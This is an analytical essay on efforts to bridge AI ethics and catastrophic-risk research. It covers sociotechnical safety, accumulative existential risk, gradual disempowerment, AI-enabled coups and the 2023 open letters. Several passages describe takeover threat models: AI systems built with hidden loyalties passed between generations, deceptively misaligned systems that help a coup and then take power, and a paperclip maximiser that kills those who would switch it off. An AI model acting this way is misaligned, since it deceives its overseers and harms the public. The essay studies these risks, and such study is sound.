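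The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* makes a similar case for studying the next 5 to 15 years. Its example, unusually structural for this group of proposals, is that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in extreme global inequality.

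Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions describe the harm but not its cause, so two researchers could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to blame a careless engineer, a market or a company's power. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers define their terms, state their assumptions and try to understand other people's motives. Later joint agendas mostly cited the paper as evidence of a divide between the communities, and were organised in other ways.

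### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that near-term and long-term researchers choose policy projects that would benefit both and cooperate on them while keeping their different outlooks. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had observed that people often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For instance, people may want to protect an endangered species because they value nature for itself or because they hope to find new medicines.

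Such an agreement needs a measure that each side wants for its own reasons and whose details depend little on the disputed theory. For example, both sides could campaign for a law that gives outside auditors access to AI models before release. An AI ethics researcher may want to know whether a model makes more errors about some groups of people, and a catastrophic-risk researcher may want to know whether it would help somebody build a weapon.

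Vague wording makes it easier for AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers to reach an agreement, but it also postpones disputes. The two groups may disagree once a regulator has to decide which models the law covers. A threshold based on computing power would cover the most advanced models but miss a program that needs little computing power and cuts off people's benefits. Stix and Maas recognised that these agreements can be brittle and treated them as a stopgap.

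Under this idea, the two groups could support the same structural remedies without accepting a structural theory of AI risk. For example, one group might want to limit corporate power for the sake of workers, and the other to slow an AI race. This requires less agreement than a shared theory would, and is probably more realistic.

The proposal reached AI ethics readers through a summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), which also included pieces on bias, privacy and facial recognition. Stix and Maas wrote the summary themselves, so its publication shows that an AI ethics organisation was willing to circulate the idea, but is little evidence that readers wanted to act on it.

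### Real failures

Another approach was to bring social research into AI safety. Baum had pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as technical work that everyone could support. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problems with failures of real systems. Both were at AI Now when they wrote it. The paper appeared online in January 2024, although its references stop around 2020.

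One case is the Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also used. The crash resembles what safety researchers call absent supervision, since the test driver was looking at a phone, but Uber's managers could also check how drivers behaved and rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe compare this with a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, in which the driver could override the car's autopilot but had relied on it too much to be ready. In both cases, the people who were supposed to use an available safety mechanism did not use it.

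So researchers from both traditions had explained the same death without mainly blaming the car's vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasised the commercial pressure on Uber's engineers, while Raji and Dobbe emphasised neglected supervision, and the decision to collect data by testing an unfinished car on public roads at pedestrians' risk. These explanations fit together well, and a joint investigation could easily have used both.

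The second safety problem was negative side effects, which people usually take to mean harms the designer did not foresee. Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may know about a harm and accept it because others will suffer it. Netflix released viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. American law protects video records unusually well. It is unclear whether Netflix would have backed down without that legal threat, and companies had done little about problems such as screen addiction, where the legal risk was smaller. Building a model can also do harm before anyone uses it, for example to the poorly paid workers who label disturbing images.

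The third problem was scalable oversight, where checking a system's work is too expensive to do often. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and no doctors felt confident enough to use the tool on actual patients before the project closed. Raji and Dobbe concluded that some tasks may be unsuitable for machine learning. IBM had more success with genetic data, which is structured and consistently recorded.

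Raji and Dobbe show that a developer could solve every technical problem listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and still run an unsafe system. Their few hand-picked cases cannot show how often AI failures have social causes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covered only accidents, so a knowing violation of privacy falls outside its scope. Raji and Dobbe wanted safety research to take account of power structures and to give affected communities meaningful ways to dissent.

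### Sociotechnical safety

In 2023 this became a public argument about what governments should fund. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had recently been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published an editorial in Science called *AI safety on whose terms?*. They observed that large AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the main technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both current and possible future dangers.

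Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, put the editorial at the top of a reading list titled *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. But in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, the institute's policy director, Chen (2023), was uneasy about the word "safety". US Vice President Kamala Harris had just given a speech that defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Many people welcomed this, but Chen was wary because the speech still built policy around "safe AI".

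Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned the approach into something a developer could use. The whole team worked at Google DeepMind. They borrowed from safety engineering the idea that testing each component separately is not enough when people and software interact in complicated ways. They therefore proposed three layers of evaluation, which they illustrated with misinformation:

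- Capability evaluation tests the system and its components, for example by measuring how often it gives false answers.
- Human interaction evaluation studies people using the system. Whether false answers deceive anyone depends on who is reading them, for what purpose, and whether the product labels them clearly.
- Systemic impact evaluation studies effects on society, the economy or the environment. Whether falsehoods damage trust in the media depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers.

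The team then collected every relevant evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023, but did not claim that the collection was complete. Few of the evaluations dealt with human interaction or systemic impact, and about three-quarters tested text. The team found 83 evaluations of how systems represent or insult social groups, but these often covered only binary gender or skin colour and neglected age, religion and social class.

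Weidinger and colleagues offered their framework as a way to coordinate the ethics and safety communities. They thought the old separation was breaking down because the same systems were now producing the risks each group worried about, on similar timescales. Tests for stereotypes and for dangerous biological knowledge can both belong to the framework's capability layer, and researchers can then ask what happens when people use the model.

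This is a practical way to share work, but it is only partly structural. The third layer is mainly about how AI changes society, and much less about how social pressures change what people do with AI. Evaluations at this layer could detect damage to public trust after a release, but they would not ordinarily examine the competition that made the company release the model early. Weidinger and colleagues recommended that companies give their evaluators resources, incentives and influence over decisions, but a company under pressure from rivals has reasons to ignore that advice.

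Other researchers have used the framework, whereas they mostly just cited the other proposals. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on what developers should do when the people labelling their data disagree, uses the three layers as its evaluation framework. The effect on Google DeepMind's planning for advanced AI is less clear. The company's 2025 safety plan put structural risks out of scope.

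### Workshops and organisations

Two meetings in 2023 brought the communities together in person. One was a workshop on 16 and 17 November, held by Stanford University and Lazar's laboratory at the Australian National University, for AI safety researchers and people working on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe the talks in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. Lazar told the participants that setting goals such as "safety" required deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

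The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued for joint work using a mathematical result from AI safety that he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person values several independent features of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising this objective will eventually leave the person arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices the missing features to get more of the included ones.

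Suppose that each feature matters to a different person. The mathematics stays the same, but anyone whose concern is missing from the objective not only misses out on the benefits but ends up worse off than before. A standard reason to fear powerful optimisers is therefore also a reason to include marginalised people in their design. Some of the audience pointed out that real features are often linked, so serving one group may also help another, in which case the conclusion might fail. The argument also doesn't determine who should decide what goes into the objective.

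Two companies described attempts to include the public. Anthropic had asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a language model and propose new ones. A model trained on the resulting rules performed as well as one trained on the company's own, and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Google DeepMind had held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities. Participants said the process made them feel empowered, but workshop attendees questioned how legitimate it could be when a leading developer ran the study and its researchers wrote the final rules.

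Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at Oxford, wanted to go much further. She argued that a few companies and governments hold enough power to decide what counts as a risk, while extracting cheap labour from poorer countries. She called for affected people to share in both design and governance, but admitted that greater inclusion might leave the underlying harms in place. Valenzuela and Harding therefore record two ideas of participation at the same event, one in which people advise a company on its model and another in which they gain some control over the company.

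The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reported that Lazar and other participants were planning more events to build up sociotechnical safety as a subfield.

The other meeting, at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, led to a written agenda the following year. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues brought together 14 people from organisations including the Future of Life Institute and King's College London, among them David Krueger, who had argued that most existential risk from AI is structural. They set out 15 proposals under three headings: governance, understanding AI systems, and improving AI's social effects.

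Several of the proposals are structural by almost any definition. Curtis and colleagues wanted research on legal liability, support for whistleblowers, and democratic decisions about AI across national borders. They also proposed experiments on which forms of public deliberation work best. To avoid "democracy washing", where consultation leaves decisions unchanged, they proposed giving public deliberation actual power over how AI is governed.

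But the team left out workshop ideas that did not involve novel research. Their two examples are creating new public institutions and changing corporate structures. They also dropped ideas that had little support or that nobody was available to discuss in depth. Excluding non-research ideas is understandable in a research agenda, but a structural diagnosis most often leads to new institutions and changes to companies, and the academic format made these most structural remedies hard to include.

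The agenda was also a little one-sided. It mostly described how existing safety research could draw on AI ethics and STS, and offered less to ethics researchers who wanted help with an existing project. Luke Thorburn, who co-wrote the agenda, worked more directly on the relationship between the communities. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argued that "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" are overlapping communities and that a simple division misdescribes the range of views. It advised individuals on how to avoid an us-versus-them conflict, and said the same lessons applied to disputes with people who want to accelerate AI.

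The AI ethics conference AIES accepted the paper. The paper's advice about how people treat each other can make them more willing to work together, but it will have limited effect if the groups compete for the same funding or want regulators to do incompatible things.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a more permanent forum for this kind of cooperation. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, has been one of its leaders, and it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Researchers from the two fields can attend the same conference and then return to separate projects, so counts of joint papers and citations are better evidence of collaboration than a shared programme of talks.

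### Power as the common cause

The most structural case for an alliance came from within the effective altruism community in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. It attributed the harms that both groups feared to the concentration of power in AI companies, which gave them a common opponent. Earlier proposals had instead looked for topics on which the two groups could cooperate.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody has to build dangerous AI. A small number of companies choose to, and they can impose risks on everybody else without much oversight. Some AI ethics researchers call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine text without understanding it. If these researchers are right, companies are giving unreliable systems authority over people's lives, and using promises of superhuman AI to attract money and excuse present harms. If catastrophic-risk researchers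 are right, the same companies are risking human extinction. The conclusion is that companies should not be able to make these decisions alone in either case.

On this view, the two groups can campaign for the same things without settling their scientific dispute. They could try to slow or stop research on the most advanced systems, reduce hype, and demand public scrutiny. Their tools would include competition law, control over computing hardware, copyright suits, and liability for harmful outputs. The precedents were campaigns in which fairly small coalitions had held back genetically modified crops and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight).

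Each side would also bring something the other lacked. AI ethics researchers had been better at deflating hype, while safety researchers had sometimes helped speed up AI. But safety researchers could bring urgency and a reason to regulate research before companies turn it into products.

One objection within the community was that large coalitions make honest reasoning harder, because people might avoid stating views their allies would find strange. The reply was that a coalition can also improve people's thinking, since no single group knows everything, and that one drawback does not show the alliance would be harmful overall. Both points are plausible, and which effect is larger would depend on whether allies could criticise each other openly.

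The claim that the scientific dispute hardly matters has a more serious weakness. If present systems are the main problem, a ban on building more capable ones would leave them in place, and wouldn't help a defendant jailed because of a simple risk score. Many harmful systems also come from organisations outside the AI race, such as hospitals that build their own cost-predicting tools. The argument is strongest for harms that come directly from the largest AI companies, where it gives the two groups a much better reason to cooperate than a shared vocabulary does.

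Nelson's recent work is also about power. *The Edge Dialogues with Dr. Alondra Nelson* (Hendrix and Tucker, 2026) records a public conversation on 22 October 2026, in which the hosts introduced her as working on the political economy of AI, the democratic governance of science and the cumulative impact of algorithmic systems. She asked who gets to build the future. She and three collaborators had been studying how people in the technology industry imagine it, and she had spent the previous 18 months reading their manifestos. Her first example came from Founders Fund, the investment firm that Peter Thiel helped to launch, which laments that nuclear-powered cars and commercial space flights never arrived.

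## Can one theory of slow catastrophe serve both groups?

Under most of the joint agendas, AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers would cooperate while each group kept its own theory of what could go wrong. Some researchers have gone further and looked for one theory in which the harms studied in AI ethics are early steps towards the catastrophe that the other group fears. If such a theory were right, the two groups would have much less reason to argue over priorities, because work on present harms would also lower the risk of catastrophe.

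### Many harms and one shock

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak openly about existential risk. He told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) cites this remark as an example of a division she thinks is mistaken.

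An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. Catastrophic-risk researchers have usually imagined one abrupt, decisive event causing the damage. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off. The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which rules out a series of smaller disasters.

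Kasirzadeh calls her alternative "accumulative existential risk". In this scenario, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a bank's trading software, and spreads to whatever depends on it. It can grow as it spreads, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects return to where they started. Past some threshold, a small further disturbance changes how the whole system behaves.

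Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its ingredients:

- Manipulation: AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and fakes so pollute the news that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories design deadlier pathogens, and people struggle to tell real records from false ones.
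- Surveillance and the erosion of trust: democracies monitor their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people start to censor themselves.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
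- Rights infringement: constant data collection destroys privacy, and officials use AI to single out some groups for extra scrutiny.

Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Errors in AI systems that would normally be minor spread through hospitals and communications. Governments with emergencies at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Nobody, including whoever planned the cyberattack, planned the collapse, so the story fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison with an avalanche.

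### Institutions that stop needing people

Another theory involves no shock. Andrew Critch, a catastrophic-risk researcher, anticipated it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), where he described "robust agent-agnostic processes". These processes continue regardless of which people or machines carry out the steps, so removing one participant does not stop them. In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade more and more with each other, and their economy gradually uses up things that people need to stay alive.

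Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues developed a broader version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The machine-learning conference ICML also published their argument, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

They begin with why institutions serve people at all. People have some direct control through voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people in order to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly cooperates. This dependence gives people bargaining power even where their formal rights are weak, and AI could remove the dependence without anyone intending it.

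In the economy, companies that replace staff with cheaper AI outcompete the rest. People lose their wages, their say in business decisions and eventually much of their influence as customers. In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, so ideas can spread without being good for people, and some will spread by exploiting human weaknesses. A state that taxes AI companies and employs AI officials can manage without its citizens' work or goodwill. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, are a partial precedent because they need to bargain less with taxpayers.

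Failures in one area make the others worse. A government that depends on revenue from automated companies has a reason to give them the rules they want, and citizens who get their news from AI systems may find it hard to organise against those rules.

This is the most structural of the theories. It easily passes the 2019 test, since a company that refuses to automate loses business to one that does. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

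*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the two theories as one category, "gradual loss of control". Its definition follows Kasirzadeh and includes weakening resilience and a critical event. But its flowchart follows Kulveit and colleagues and requires no critical event. In it, AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Merging the theories hides a difference in what happens to institutions. In Kasirzadeh's account they break down, so backup generators would help. In gradual disempowerment backup generators would do nothing, because the institutions may work better than ever but no longer serve people.

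### A few people with loyal machines

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same dependence on people but adds someone who wants to escape it. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse orders, but advanced AI could let a leader replace them.

A head of state might do this openly. In one of Forethought's examples, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order. A company's chief executive might do it secretly, by telling an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until compromised systems reached the army.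 A few insiders could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a political campaign.

The AI Now Institute also fears this concentration of power, but in different hands. AI Now describes companies that grow powerful through ordinary and mostly legal business, such as supplying governments and buying up data and computing power. Forethought worries about executives, heads of state and military officers overthrowing the constitutional order. Both organizations could be concerned about the head of a leading AI company, but for different conduct.

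The remedies overlap about as much as the lists do. Forethought recommends more government oversight of leading AI companies and more disclosure of what their models can do, which AI ethics researchers could readily support. It also recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing the strongest capabilities among several independent parties, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. A government could do all three and still let an algorithm cut off people's benefits. Critics of corporate power might also question whether armies should buy these systems at all.

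Under the 2019 categories, a coup would count as misuse because somebody intends it, but the automation that makes supporters unnecessary is structural. This mixture could suit AI ethics better than a purely structural theory does, since there is a person to hold accountable and a set of conditions to change. It is also more specific than the 2023 case for an alliance, in which the common opponent was AI companies in general.

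### How capable the AI has to be

Many AI ethics researchers doubt that superhuman AI is coming soon, so they would be hard to persuade of a theory that depends on it. Kasirzadeh's theory assumes the least about future AI. She says it does not need superintelligence, and she can cite past events such as the Greek phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians. But her scenario for 2040 assumes more capable AI than her theory requires. In that scenario, new jobs never appear because AI systems handle their own maintenance, improvement and even creative development.

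Gradual disempowerment requires AI that outperforms human experts in many connected fields, although that capability can arrive in small steps. Forethought's argument requires the most capable AI, with systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks, and robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, Forethought said these abilities were far beyond existing AI but might plausibly arrive within five to ten years.

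Some evidence about present systems bears on the less demanding theories. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This supports one of Kasirzadeh's premises, that infrastructure is growing more exposed, but we can't infer from it how likely a collapse is.

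*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real chatbot use. It defines a chatbot as disempowering someone when it leads them to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Deference alone does not count. Competition connects this to the work of Kulveit and colleagues. If people working with AI produce work that expresses different values than people would express working alone, and still win because they are faster, then important parts of the economy and culture will drift away from what people value. This plausibly links private conversations to a structural problem, but the argument about competition is still conditional.

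In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, governments will still need people, and both gradual disempowerment and the most extreme coups become much less likely. Kasirzadeh's theory could still be true, since it doesn't require a state without officials.

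Her theory is more exposed to an objection from the linguist Emily Bender (2026), who argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says people use the term for protein models, chess programs, translation, face matching and text generators, and that grouping them together is partly marketing. MISTER combines recommender systems, internet-connected refrigerators, trading software and tools for designing pathogens. On Bender's view, calling all of this "AI" suggests one cause where there are several. Kasirzadeh could reply that her theory only requires the harms to interact, whatever caused them. That seems right, but if the causes differ, there is less reason to expect a policy aimed at AI in general to address all the harms.

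### Who suffers first

AI ethics researchers usually want to know which people a system harms. Kasirzadeh includes discrimination in her general list of social risks, citing the study of the health-care algorithm. But MISTER doesn't list discrimination as a separate risk. It appears under rights infringement, as unfair profiling, and the story's events from blackout to war would unfold much the same way without it. She acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, and says the story uses those with the potential for significant systemic impact.

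That basis for an alliance is awkward for fairness research. If harms matter because they weaken society as a whole, a severe harm to a small group with little power may rank low, since it destabilises very little. Correcting the hospital algorithm helped sick patients, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the collapse of 2040. Kasirzadeh does not say that such harms matter less. Somebody could accept her theory and still care about them for their own sake, but that reason is separate from her theory, and AI ethics already had it.

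Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about humanity losing influence, but their mechanism implies that the people whose work and consent institutions need least should lose out first. This agrees with *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), which argues that marginalised populations bear the economic effects of chatbots. But some people, such as those on disability benefits or migrants without a vote, never had much of the bargaining power that AI is expected to remove. Scholars of structural injustice have spent decades documenting how institutions treat such people. Their work would be good evidence for the theory of gradual disempowerment, and probably the best contribution that AI ethics could make to it.

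In Forethought's account, political opponents are among the first at risk, because a government with loyal AI can use it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda before any coup. Civil servants and soldiers lose their jobs, so they can no longer refuse orders. An AI ethics researcher would add that states rarely surveil everyone equally.

### From serious harm to existential harm

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace observes that some people fear extinction but are perhaps indifferent to total unemployment, while others take moderate unemployment seriously but regard extinction as science fiction. Grace considers unemployment and extinction basically the same issue and expects them to happen together in likely scenarios.

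Each theory has to explain why the harm would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but it doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic is a doubtful example of permanent harm, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered.

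She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and recommends better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing warnings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. That may well be good policy, but she leaves the critical thresholds and the simulations to future work. She therefore makes only a modest claim, that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. She mentions a weaker version, accumulative catastrophic risk, which drops the claim that recovery is impossible. It is easier to defend and would justify most of the same monitoring.

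*Gradual Disempowerment* answers more directly that people who are no longer economically or politically useful have no leverage to win back control. Kulveit and colleagues add that human flourishing takes a large share of the world's resources, so a system that doesn't need people could eventually leave them without enough to survive.

Some catastrophic-risk researchers are unconvinced by the theory. They think the most believable versions of slow catastrophe either involve misaligned AI, which pursues goals its owners did not choose, or leave a small group of humans in power. They argue that if AI systems did what people wanted, citizens could own shares in the automated economy or tax it, and could ask the AI which forms of government would end in disempowerment and avoid those. Defenders of the theory reply that much depends on what "aligned" means. A system that does what its developer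 wants does not protect anyone else, and holding a share of the whole economy may be difficult while it is changing quickly.

The objection would hardly reassure AI ethics researchers, many of whom already warn of something close to a future in which a few owners control everything. Whether machines or people end up in charge matters a great deal to catastrophic-risk researchers, but it therefore matters less to those who study the people left out in either case.

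A coup could become permanent because a leader with a loyal AI workforce would not depend on other people. The leader could discard even close allies, and AI systems could preserve the leader's goals far into the future. Controlling the whole world would also require the country at the frontier of AI to gain an extreme advantage over all others. Forethought acknowledges that deceptively misaligned systems could also help with the coup and then take power themselves, which would be the older idea of a decisive catastrophe, brought about with human help.

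The most developed objection from the social sciences comes from Jedlička (2026), whose *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops under its own momentum while society adapts. Jedlička argues that in both scenarios feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would organise, governments would reverse course and countries would diverge.

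People also act on what they believe about a technology. A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it. The expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity" and does not predict that it would turn out well.

His criticism is mostly fair. Kasirzadeh's theory allows for partial recoveries, and citizens do resist surveillance in her account of politics, but their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely and so contributes to collapse. The objection is weaker against the final stage of gradual disempowerment, when strikes no longer work because nobody needs the strikers' labour. Until then, workers and voters still have leverage, and the main disagreement is about whether they will use it in time. Jedlička's historical cases give reason to hope that they will, but don't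 settle the question.

Catastrophic-risk researchers who expect a sudden jump in AI capability have a different worry about all accounts of gradual catastrophe. If people believe the danger builds slowly, they may think they can fix things later and so tolerate continued development.

### Institutions and resilience first

A third position accepts that AI will change a great deal but does not commit to any of these routes to disaster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation on 10 November and set out its outlook. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of social change to depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt.

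This builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. By late 2026 they and Bommasani were also planning to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

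Kapoor and colleagues criticise the belief that superintelligence will overcome every practical obstacle, which they call "technological determinism". They attribute it to many AI executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI down. They also criticise people at the other extreme, who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and try to limit AI's adoption. Kapoor and colleagues grant that delay can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as in resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Some labour and anti-surveillance campaigners who work with AI ethics researchers would probably belong to this second group, though they might answer that they want to stop particular uses of AI, not preserve the status quo.

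Kapoor and colleagues favour many defences against AI risk, of which alignment is only one. They think resilience is the most neglected and should become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, reach a similar diagnosis, though their outlook is much gloomier. They place social media, gradual disempowerment and extinction on one path, and blame society's loss of its ability to absorb the shocks of new technologies.

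Resilience is the obvious remedy for accumulative risk, and both groups could work on it without agreeing about superintelligence. A hospital that can still function when its software fails is safer under almost any theory. Resilience does less to address gradual disempowerment, because a government that no longer needs its citizens could be extremely resilient. It also doesn't fully address structural injustice, since a hospital can recover quickly from a cyberattack and still give some patients less care than others. Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform as well as resilience, so their approach could address both problems, but only if the reforms give more power to the people institutions can most easily ignore.

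In a later study (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh focus on research problems that the two fields share rather than on a shared theory. They doubt that the communities or their worldviews can be united, and suggest that uniting them may not even be desirable, because a forced synthesis could weaken independent lines of research.

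## Why did each group go on distrusting the other?

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and its rivals' rush to catch up alarmed both AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers in the spring of 2023. People in both groups publicly condemned the race, and within days they were also condemning each other.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In its best-known passage, the signatories warned of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Most of their demands were more ordinary, such as audits, liability for harm from AI, and markings to distinguish synthetic media from real media. They also objected to leaving decisions about AI to unelected technology executives.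 As evidence that AI could be dangerous, they cited research including the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. Gebru had lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the paper (she said the company fired her, and the company said she resigned) and now ran the Distributed AI Research Institute. On 31 March the four replied that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, and had proposed them in 2021. But they thought fearmongering about imaginary digital minds overshadowed the good ideas. They blamed the harm on choices made by people and companies, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products.

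The March signatories described the race as out of control, while the four critics called it a set of decisions driven by profit. These descriptions are compatible, since a company can choose to race for profit and still be unable to end the race by stopping. But they differ on who is responsible. An AI ethics researcher hears "out of control" as an excuse for the executives, and a catastrophic-risk researcher hears the critics' word "imaginary" as a dismissal of the main reason for stopping.

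On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. People who agree on little else can sign such a short text, which is how an incompletely theorized agreement works. But the statement left out everything in the March letter that an AI ethics researcher might have supported. It didn't mention the race to develop AI, audits or companies, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

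### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the letters relied most on the distraction argument, that attention to future catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, observes that existential risk from AI had by then come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, attention that the critics saw as the problem.

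*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In this reconstruction, such talk increases hype and investment. It also leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, companies to frame public debate around future risks, and politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. If these effects draw effort away from present harms, the argument concludes, the talk is a distraction.

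All four effects concern industry and politics, but the best experiments are about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments run with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks. Other groups read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

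If existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, those who have just read about it should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment (3,000 people) | Final experiment (4,800 people) |
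|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
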